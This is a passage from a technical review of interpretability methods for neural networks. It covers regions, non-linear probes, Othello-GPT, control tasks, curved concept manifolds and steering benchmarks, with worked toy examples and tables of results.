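These figures come from different tests. For an SAE, a language model judged whether each vector's existing description fitted the text, while for a local shift, people judged whether the shift placed the activation among similar examples. The centre also includes whatever all activations in the layer share, which can make it very long, so one good label for the centre may account for most of the score.

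The reconstructions themselves were about equally accurate overall. The table shows the mean squared error, with clusters that have only a centre for comparison.

| Model and layer | SAE | 32,000 regions | 32,000 centres only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma 2, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama 3.1, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3.1, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

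Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs had lower error in every setting, but the mixture had lower error in two of the four layers. In layer 8 of Llama, even the centres alone had lower error than the SAE, which suggests that this SAE fitted the layer badly. The largest mixture also has about 352,000 vectors, counting centres and directions, compared with 65,000 or 131,000 for the SAEs.

Another test measured whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that carries a particular fact. Researchers swapped that part between two inputs and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. The facts were a city's continent, language or country, and the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. DBM uses labels to learn which neurons to swap, and DAS uses them to learn a set of directions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

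| Model | Fact | PCA | SAE | Regions | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma 2 | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 2 | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
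| Llama 3.1 | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAEs every time. But Shafran and colleagues fitted the mixture to the benchmark's training examples, while the SAEs were trained on general text. They also used labels to choose which parts of the mixture to swap.

The results also don't show that the facts require separate regions. For facts about cities, a single cloud covering the whole space did as well as the mixture. For the answer position, the single cloud reached only 35%, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that harder cases need local structure. But PCA, which also uses one set of directions for the whole space, nearly matched the mixture on Gemma and beat it on Llama, so the single cloud may have failed because it had too few directions.

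The evidence from steering is more favourable to regions. To steer with a region, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation part of the way towards its centre:

new activation = (1 − *α*)*a* + *αμ<sub>k</sub>*

with *α* between 0 and 1. They scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the concept. The median score was about twice as high as for SAE vectors on Gemma and a third higher on Llama, apart from layer 8. The text was slightly less fluent on average. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

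A region's centre seems to work better as a point to move activations towards than as a direction to add to them. In one layer of Gemma, moving activations towards the centre scored 0.24, while adding multiples of the centre, as one would with a concept vector, scored 0.12.

### Centroids and convex hulls

The region and direction views are sometimes compatible. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) divides the space in the same way as the polytope view, but replaces each activation with a "centroid" that summarises how the network processes inputs in that area. Examples with the same feature then line up along directions in the space of centroids. Lee and colleagues list earlier work on centroids, by Walker and others in 2025, among the counterexamples to linear representation. That work examined handwritten digits in the image network DINOv2 and the word "an" in GPT-2 Large, both in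 the final layer. A feature can therefore be a direction in the space of centroids even if it is not one in activation space.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proposes a different geometry for the DINO family of image networks. It builds on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's idea that a concept is a *convex* region, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. In this proposal, each region consists of all the weighted averages of a few extreme points, called archetypes, and an activation is a sum of one point from each of several regions.

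For example, let "rabbit" be (4, 0) and "hare" (0, 4) in a region for animals, and let "left" be (0, 0) and "right" (2, 2) in a region for position. An image patch on the right that looks three quarters like a rabbit and one quarter like a hare is then at

0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) + (2, 2) = (5, 3)

The design of a transformer makes this plausible, because each attention component outputs a weighted average of vectors and the network adds the outputs of several components. But a transformer also has non-linear steps, so the design alone doesn't prove that its activations have this form.

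In layout B, "striped" and "plain" can't both be convex regions. The point (2, 2) is halfway between the zebra and the tiger, and also halfway between the cow and the lion, so it would have to belong to both regions.

### Faults that regions share with vectors

A region also belongs to one layer, and the choice of layer affects the result. In the bird network, some region classifiers in earlier layers did no better than classifiers trained on shuffled labels. A researcher who tested only those layers might conclude that the network doesn't encode those attributes, although later layers do.

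The choice of examples matters as much as it does for a CAV. In a small test on text, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a region for "positive adjective" with lines of poetry as the negative examples. It was 87% accurate, but some of that accuracy may come from recognising poetry. They also tested TCAR scores on images of birds with new backgrounds, and the correlation with human annotations fell only from 0.86 to 0.82. However, they didn't replace the concept examples, so this doesn't show that another probe dataset would produce the same region.

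A curved border also doesn't separate concepts that always occur together, such as "red" and "triangle" in the E3 version of Elements. Its flexibility may make this problem worse, because a region can pick up any property that distinguishes the two sets of examples, including one that no single direction captures.

Regions found without labels may change from run to run, as SAE vectors do. Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the starting centres and reported how far apart the final centres were within a run, but they did not report whether separate runs found the same centres.

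Regions are also less informative than vectors about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a striped shirt is at (10, −2) in layout B, far from all four animals. Its concept density is about −0.003, slightly on the plain side, only because the lion is the nearest animal. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the mixture, which can assign an unusual activation to the nearest region even when no region fits.

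## A concept as a non-linear function of the activations

A region marks an activation as striped or not. A function *g* can also give the degree to which the concept is present, and it doesn't have to be linear. In layout B, the zebra is at (4, 4), the tiger at (0, 0), the cow at (0, 4) and the lion at (4, 0). One function that fits "striped" there is

*g*(*a*) = (*a*<sub>1</sub> − 2)(*a*<sub>2</sub> − 2)

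Its gradient is (*a*<sub>2</sub> − 2, *a*<sub>1</sub> − 2), so the direction of "more striped" depends on the starting point.

| Animal | *g* | Gradient of *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 4 | (2, 2) |
| Tiger | 4 | (−2, −2) |
| Cow | −4 | (2, −2) |
| Lion | −4 | (−2, 2) |

If a fixed vector points towards more stripes at the zebra, it points towards fewer at the tiger, so no single CAV works for both. But the gradient gives the direction of more stripes only locally. Following it from the cow leads to (2, 2), where *g* is 0 and the gradient vanishes, so the path stops before reaching a striped animal.

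The concept density in the previous section is a non-linear function of the activations, built from distances to examples. More often, researchers train a small neural network to predict the concept from the activations.

### Concept Gradient

Bai and colleagues use such a function to measure how much a class output *f* changes for each unit of the concept. If the layer had a single neuron, the chain rule would give the answer:

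*df*/*dg* = *f*′(*a*) / *g*′(*a*)

For example, if the output rises three times as fast as the concept when the activation increases, the result is 3.

With many neurons, different changes to the activations can raise the concept by the same amount. An object could become redder with or without a change of shape. Bai and colleagues take the shortest such change, which runs along the gradient of *g*. The step ∇*g* / |∇*g*|² raises the concept at a rate of exactly 1, because its dot product with ∇*g* is 1. The matching change in the output is the dot product of this step with the output's own gradient:

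Concept Gradient = (∇*f* · ∇*g*) / |∇*g*|²

In layout B, the zebra score has the gradient (1, 1), so the Concept Gradient at the zebra is (2 + 2) / 8 = 0.5. The tiger score has the gradient (−1, −1), and the Concept Gradient at the tiger is also 0.5. At the cow and the lion, it is −0.5 for their own classes. Stripes therefore count in favour of both striped classes and against both plain ones.

If the concept function is linear, with the fixed gradient *v*, the formula becomes ∇*f* · *v* / |*v*|². TCAV's conceptual sensitivity divides by |*v*| instead. The two values have the same sign, so they give the same TCAV score, but ranking concepts by the size of these values can give different orders. Suppose the output is 0.1 times concept 1 plus concept 2. One neuron, *a*<sub>1</sub>, stores concept 1 at a hundredth of its size, and another, *a*<sub>2</sub>, stores concept 2 at full size. The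 output is then 10*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>. The conceptual sensitivities are 10 and 1, which puts concept 1 first, while Concept Gradient recovers the true effects of 0.1 and 1. Bai and colleagues found that the choice of divisor made almost no difference to the rankings in a trained image network.

Dividing by |∇*g*|² also has a drawback, because the result can become very large where the concept function is nearly flat. At (2.1, 2.1) in layout B, the Concept Gradient for the zebra score is 10, twenty times its value at the zebra.

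The formula extends to several concepts at once, but its results then have a different meaning. Suppose the output is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and the overlapping concepts are *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.1*x*<sub>2</sub>. The formula gives about 1 and 1.09 if the concepts are treated separately, but −9 and 10 if they are treated jointly. The first value becomes −9 because raising the first concept by 1 while holding the second fixed means lowering *x*<sub>2</sub> by 10, so the output falls by 9. Bai and colleagues recommend treating concepts separately, which agreed far better with human labels.

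### Tests of Concept Gradient

The first test used a small network with two inputs between −1.65 and 1.65. The concepts were sin(0.54*x*<sub>1</sub>) and sin(0.92*x*<sub>2</sub>), and the network learned to output 0.36 times the first plus 0.23 times the second, so those two weights are the concepts' true effects. Concept Gradient estimated them with a mean squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.0347 for CAVs in the best of three layers.

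The non-linearity here is mild because both sines rise steadily over the whole range, whereas "striped" reverses direction in layout B. Some of the CAVs' error may also come from the different divisor, because a conceptual sensitivity isn't measured in units of the concept.

For a more realistic test, Bai and colleagues took networks that recognise 200 bird species and fine-tuned copies of them to predict 112 visible attributes. They then ranked the attributes by importance for each image. The table shows the share of a bird's actual attributes that ranked in the top 30.

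| Network | TCAV | Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| ResNet50 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| VGG16 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

These figures don't match the paper's introduction, which reports a much smaller lead of 6% when each method uses its best layer and 30% when averaged across layers.

The benchmark also has the same weakness as the one for TCAR scores. It counts the attributes a bird has rather than the ones the network uses. As in the digit experiment, a concept model could do well just by recognising the species, because the attribute labels came from a majority vote within each species.

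The choice of concept model had a large effect. With gradients taken at the pixels, the share for Inception v3 was 0.87 when the concept model was a fine-tuned copy of the same network and 0.54 when it was a ResNet50. When the copy started from general ImageNet weights instead of the bird classifier's, the share was 0.58, although accuracy at predicting the attributes fell only from 97% to 92%. Two functions can agree on most examples and still have quite different gradients, just as two CAVs can both detect a concept well and point in different directions.

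Bai and colleagues recommend using the latest layer from which a concept model can still reach its full accuracy, because earlier layers contain redundant information and the concept model and the classifier may rely on different parts of it. In all three bird networks, the results were best at about the recommended layer.

They also tried the method on the records of 1,700 heart attack patients to see which complications a model associated with death. A second heart attack and chronic heart failure scored highest, at 3.5 and 3.3, and angina scored lowest, at −1.4. These scores largely fit the medical literature. One exception is rupture of the heart muscle, which is usually fatal but scored 1.6, below an irregular heartbeat at 2.3.

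### The Othello board

The case for a non-linear function can depend heavily on how the concept is defined, as results from the board game Othello show. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "A4", not the rules or the board. The next move the model rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time.

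To find out whether the model represented the board, they trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer, not much better than the 27% for a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%.

Li and colleagues then used the non-linear probe's gradient to edit the activations until the probe classified a disc as the other colour. If the model used this information, its predictions should fit the altered board. It averaged 0.12 errors per position about which moves were legal on that board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. They concluded that the representation was fundamentally non-linear.

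Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest accuracy in any layer | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
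| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

With the new labels, linear probes did better in every layer than the earlier non-linear probes. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe for these labels succeeds even in a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

Linear probes failed on the old labels for the same reason that no vector works in layout B. Let neuron 1 be 4 when black is about to move and 0 when white is. Let neuron 2 be 4 when a square holds the mover's own disc and 0 when it holds the opponent's. Black discs are then at (4, 4) and (0, 0), and white discs are at (0, 4) and (4, 0). In the blog post *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world*, Nanda suggests that the non-linear probe had learned to combine these two simpler features. A linear probe trained only on black's turns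 was almost perfect, and one trained on white's turns pointed in nearly the opposite direction.

The simpler account also works for editing. Nanda and colleagues added a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations in each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the 0.12 for the gradient method. Success with the non-linear probe had shown that the model used the information the probe picked up, but not that it used the categories "black" and "white".

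A concept can therefore look non-linear because people chose a different concept from the one the network represents. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity that appears in the law of gravity.

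But redefining the concept can't justify the linear view in every case, because someone free to choose the concept after looking at the activations could always find a linear one. In layout B, *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> is a good linear measure of "more like a zebra than a tiger", but that doesn't help a person who wants to know about stripes. "Mine" and "yours" are convincing because they suit a model that plays both sides, and because editing the activations along their vectors changes the model's moves as expected.

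### Finding a concept or computing it

A flexible probe may compute the concept instead of finding it in the network. A powerful enough probe could recover the list of Othello moves from the activations and then replay the game. The probes of Li and colleagues couldn't do this, since they were wrong at least 25% of the time on a network with random weights. But they probably computed part of the concept, by combining whose turn it was with whose disc it was. A comparison with a random network can't detect that, because a random network doesn't provide those simpler features either.

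Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied probes that label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or another of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of the language model ELMo. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only memorise them. They define

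selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 neurons each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probes gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task and more than 20 on the random one. Their high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the layer encodes parts of speech in any organised way. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to 10 neurons made the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is the usual way to restrain a probe, but it didn't reliably improve selectivity.

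Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

The same control would suit the bird experiment, with attributes assigned to each species at random.

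One weakness of control tasks is that the score depends on the network as well as the probe. A probe can only memorise a random label for each word if the activations reveal which word it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. The method it describes scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look the least selective of the methods compared, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

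Researchers still use control tasks, and Barez and colleagues present them as the baseline for a probe's accuracy. The random labels can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. Shuffling the labels among activations from the same position tests for this. The average AUC was higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes detect more than position.

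### When any algorithm fits any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing the activations and watching the output can't establish that a concept comes from the network rather than the probe if the function is flexible enough. The test assumes that a concept that came only from the probe couldn't be used to control the network's output, and this assumption fails for such functions.

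*Causal abstraction* is a way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers learn a reversible map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then swap the value of one variable between two inputs, translate the result back into activations and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that

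- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- no layer loses any information about the input
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

This result is possible when every input produces a distinct activation vector. A flexible map can then identify the input from its vector, compute the value the algorithm would have at that point and relabel the activations to match.

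In practice, such maps worked even on networks that couldn't do the task. One experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, for the order of the names. In language models with random weights, 100% of the swaps succeeded with non-linear maps. For a model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The success of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely.

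The theorem doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn a perfect map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. The maps failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences. Held-out sentences with familiar names had not exposed this problem.

The argument applies less directly to the Othello edits. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the swaps succeed, whereas Li and colleagues trained their probe only to predict the board state and tested the edits afterwards. If the probe had merely memorised boards, there would be no particular reason to expect edits based on it to change the model's moves correctly.

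### What a linear probe can miss

One response is to use only linear probes and maps. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) studies speech models with linear regression, partly because it is easier to interpret, and acknowledges that it may miss non-linear relationships.

The restriction can hide information that a network uses. Suppose the next layer in layout B has two neurons that replace negative values with zero. One computes *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> − 6, and the other computes 2 − *a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>.

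| Animal | First new neuron | Second new neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tiger | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum identifies the striped animals perfectly, and later layers could base any decision on it. A linear probe would detect stripes in the next layer but not in the original one. Testing several layers therefore reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of missing a concept, because a network may use the information without ever representing it linearly. Lee and colleagues list several features that researchers have found in curved arrangements, such as the days of the week in a circle.

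When a non-linear probe is more accurate than a linear one, the linear probe may have missed a concept, or the non-linear probe may be powerful enough to learn the task itself. Accuracy alone is often not enough to distinguish the two. Hewitt and Liang also tested probes that predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on. A probe with one hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the nearest equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words. The extra accuracy could have come from grammar that the bilinear probe missed, but the probe with one hidden layer also scored 93.0% on random labels. When they chose settings that made both probes more selective, the bilinear probe was slightly more accurate, at 91.0% against 90.5%. A probe with two hidden layers still reached 92.8%, though its selectivity was only 3.0.

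Sutter and colleagues see no general solution. They suggest using linear maps when there is reason to expect a linear representation, and otherwise balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity. The probe with 10 hidden neurons is one way to strike that balance. In layout B, a probe with only two hidden neurons would be enough to find the stripes.

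## Whether one direction is enough for a concept

The choice between a linear probe and a flexible one depends on how networks usually arrange concepts, because a linear probe can miss a concept and a flexible one can compute the concept itself rather than read it from the network. The standard reason for preferring vectors is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

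### The strong and the weak form

In 2024, Smith distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis, which covers every feature a network uses, from a weak form, which covers only some of them. A single counterexample is enough to refute the strong form. Lee and colleagues object that hardly anything could refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that it never covered the feature in question.

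Supporting examples don't establish a general result either. Studies of "gender" may be looking at different features, since some examine the step from "king" to "queen" and others examine bias in sentences about nurses. Results also change with the test. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. And new models keep replacing the ones researchers have studied.

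This is why Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset in each claim, and to distinguish whether a model encodes a feature from whether it uses it. A claim such as "Layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B represents the sentiment of these film reviews linearly, with at most 5% errors" can be proved wrong. But confirming it gives little evidence about other features or models.

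The proposal also weakens the case for justifying a linear method by citing the hypothesis in general. The main mathematical results supporting the hypothesis apply only to the last layer, just before the model turns its activations into word probabilities. Experiments mostly find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers, and researchers don't yet know why.

### Directions that steer as predicted

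The best evidence for directions comes from steering. Turner and colleagues (2023) used vectors to make the output of several language models more positive or less toxic. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing its activation made the model write about the bridge. Other studies have steered refusal, flattery and truthfulness. Adding the "mine" and "yours" vectors in Othello-GPT also changed the model's moves as expected.

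The training data can affect whether a model represents a relation linearly. Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a linear function could turn a model's activations for one thing, such as a country, into those for a related thing, such as its capital. This worked for pairs that often occur together in the training text but failed for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives.

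Steering can succeed even when a concept is not a single direction. If the days of the week lie on a curve, adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday still turns Monday's activations into Tuesday's. The curve shows up only when someone adds the same vector to another day's activations and doesn't get the next day's.

### Circles, spirals and magnitudes

Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The table shows an idealised version with a radius of 1.

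| Day | Axis 1 | Axis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same value on axis 1, and no other single direction puts the days in the order of the week, because the days repeat in a cycle. The vector for "one day later" also depends on the starting day. It is (−0.38, 0.78) from Monday to Tuesday and (0, −0.87) from Thursday to Friday. When Engels and colleagues replaced the angle for one day with the angle for another, the model's predictions changed, which is evidence that the model uses the circle.

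Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three language models arrange the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral. A spiral combines a straight axis with a rotation. Position along the axis can therefore increase steadily with a number's size, while two other directions represent the number's place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit.

Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of exception in recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary of it. These networks coded a token's position by magnitude rather than direction. In a simplified version, the first token adds its vector at full length and the second adds its vector at a tenth of that length. With only two tokens, A and B, the four possible sequences contain these amounts of A's vector:

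| Sequence | Amount of A's vector | Is the second token A? |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 0 | no |
| BA | 0.1 | yes |
| AB | 1 | no |
| AA | 1.1 | yes |

The answers alternate, so no threshold separates them. B's vector doesn't help, because its amount is always 1.1 minus the amount of A's.

If a "direction" means a single dimension, these cases refute the strong form of the hypothesis.

### How a curve fits into a few linear dimensions

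A concept's *manifold* is the curve or surface on which the activations for its different values lie. A *subspace* is a flat part of activation space that passes through the origin, such as a line or a plane. The circle formed by the days of the week is a curved manifold in a two-dimensional subspace.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, argues that such manifolds are compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. He writes the point for a concept value *z* as

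*f*<sub>1</sub>(*z*)*u*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*z*)*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f<sub>d</sub>*(*z*)*u<sub>d</sub>*

where the *u* are fixed vectors and each *f* is a function that a linear probe can read from the activations. For the days, *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the cosine and sine of the angle. The shape of the manifold determines which properties of the concept are linear.

In the plane of the days, a straight boundary cuts the circle into two arcs, so a linear probe can detect any run of neighbouring days, such as Wednesday alone, the weekend or the working week. It can't detect "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", because those days aren't neighbours. Within the same circle, then, "weekend" needs one direction, the day itself needs two, and "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" needs a non-linear function.

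Modell's method searches for functions of a concept that a linear probe can predict well, then finds the vector for each. He applied it to Llama 2 7B, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books. The most predictable function was almost exactly the year itself, which matches Gurnee and Tegmark's earlier finding that the model represents time linearly. But a linear probe could also predict several curved functions of the year. After a rotation, the five most predictable functions roughly separated the decades, and a linear probe explained 34–44% of the variation in each for new titles.

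Modell then added the manifold's vector for a target year to the activations for 1,400 titles. In the early and middle layers, this made the model more likely to give a release date within two years of the target. Modell compared these results with unsteered runs, not with steps along a straight "year" vector, so the curve can steer the model but may not be better than a line.

### Separating straight parts from curved ones

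A single activation can combine straight and curved representations. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) separate the two by looking at how activations vary around it. The *tangent space* at an activation consists of the directions in which it can move slightly without leaving the manifold.

Suppose neuron 1 measures how striped something is, and neurons 2 and 3 place the day on a circle. A description of a striped object on a Monday might give the activations (3, 1, 0). Slightly more stripes would move the activations along (1, 0, 0). A slightly later day would move them along (0, 0, 1), because movement around a circle is at right angles to the radius. Projecting the activations onto these two directions gives (3, 0, 0), the part for stripes, and leaves (0, 1, 0), the part for the day.

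Mackey and colleagues tested this on a small network with two tasks. The network used circles to add numbers that wrap around at 53, like the hours on a clock, and straight directions to represent a short list of numbers it had to reproduce. Keeping only the tangent part left the list task almost intact and reduced addition to guessing. Keeping only the remainder had the opposite effect.

They then applied the split to three language models, using the J-lens, which translates middle-layer activations into words the model may go on to produce. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the tangent part alone revealed the expected words better than the full activations did in five of six tests, and about equally well in the sixth. Arithmetic was different in the other two models. OLMo 2 7B gave better results with the remainder, and Llama 3.2 3B gave worse results with either part alone.

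This suggests that much of what the models represent is locally straight, with arithmetic as a partial exception. However, the J-lens is a linear function, so it may be better at reading the straight parts. The split is also only approximate, because a straight line that misses the origin leaves a remainder too, and a curve other than a circle around the origin can leave something in the tangent part.

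### AxBench and MAxBench

AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) compares ways of steering a language model towards a concept that is either present or absent. A second language model gives each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept, how fluently it reads and how well it follows the instruction. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any rating is low. Simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders, and steering generally did somewhat worse than asking for the concept in the prompt.

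*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) extends this to concepts with many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. It adds a fourth rating, diversity, which measures how evenly the outputs cover a concept's members and categories, so steering toward "animals" that produces only lions gets a low diversity rating.

They had GPT-5 write sentences that end in a member of the concept, such as a clue about the Great Pyramid that ends in "Egypt". They recorded the activations just before the last word, and each method turned these into a shape that represents the whole concept. To test a shape, they drew random points from it and moved the model's activations part of the way towards each point, as Shafran and colleagues did with the centre of a region.

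The ten methods produce five kinds of shape:

- **A single direction.** One method uses the difference of means. The other, ReFT-r1, trains a vector both to detect the concept and to steer towards it.
- **An affine subspace.** This is a flat shape with its own centre, so it doesn't have to pass through the origin. In layout A, the zebra at (4, 2) and the tiger at (2, 4) have their centre at (3, 3) and differ along (1, −1), so both lie on the line (3, 3) + *q*(1, −1). Five methods find the directions in different ways, such as PCA or the differences between the means of every pair of values. All five use the mean of the concept's examples as the centre.
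- **A set of SAE vectors.** The method picks those that best predict the concept.
- **A Gaussian region.** This is the best match from a mixture like the one in the section on regions.
- **A spline.** This is a smooth curve through the mean activations of values that have an order.

The table gives the average scores out of 2. It omits splines, which Appapogu and colleagues tested mainly on days. The last row shows a baseline that scatters points around the concept's centre in every direction.

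| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 3.5 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Difference of means | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| SAE vectors | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian region | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Affine subspaces | 1.54–1.59 | 1.22–1.26 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.35–1.45 |
| Points around the centre | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

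Affine subspaces beat single directions in all four models. The best subspace led the difference of means by 0.55 points on Gemma 3 1B but by only 0.13 on Llama, where its score had a standard deviation of 0.45 across concepts and subsets of the data. The Gaussian region was slightly ahead on Qwen and far behind on Llama and the larger Gemma. It may have fallen behind partly because only one region was used, and a concept can span several.

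Much of the advantage of affine subspaces came from the centre. Scores fell in every model when the researchers moved the same subspaces to the origin. The number of directions mattered much less, and scores were similar with one to 16 directions. On Gemma 3 1B, a baseline of points scattered around the centre did nearly as well as the Gaussian region. The baseline failed in the other models, and on Qwen its fluency rating fell to 0.27 out of 2.

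These results support the claim that steering needs a good centre more than the claim that one direction is too few. The single directions had no centre, so their random points were multiples of the vector, spread around zero. If the researchers drew these points as they describe, about half of the multiples were negative and pointed away from the concept. The ratings on Gemma 3 1B fit this explanation. Text steered with the difference of means was almost as diverse as text steered with the affine subspaces (1.42 against 1.49–1.55) but expressed the concept much less (0.63 against 1.50–1.64).

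Steering provides more direct evidence against using a single vector for a concept. Appapogu and colleagues report that the usual method, adding a multiple of the vector to the activations, often produced outputs that covered only a few members of the concept.

For the days of the week, they also tested splines, both with all seven days and with some days left out:

| Method | Qwen 3.5 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
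|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.80 | 1.86 | 1.87 |
| Difference of means | 0.55 | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| Affine subspaces | 1.70–1.72 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.76–1.84 |
| Spline, all days | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.93 |
| Spline, some days missing | 1.64 | 1.69 | 1.84 |

With all the days available, the spline beat all five affine methods on the larger Gemma, led them by only 0.01 on Qwen, and did worse than all of them on Llama, although Appapogu and colleagues call splines the best method for days in this setting. The affine methods in this comparison also had to work with some days missing. Under the same conditions, the spline tied with the best affine method on Gemma and did worse than the best on Llama and Qwen. A flat plane around the right centre contains the whole circle of days, so the curve adds little here.

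Prompting had the highest average score in the three larger models. It did badly on Gemma 3 1B because that model often failed to include the concept when prompted to. In the second table, steering beat prompting only with the spline on the larger Gemma.

### Sparse autoencoders on curved concepts

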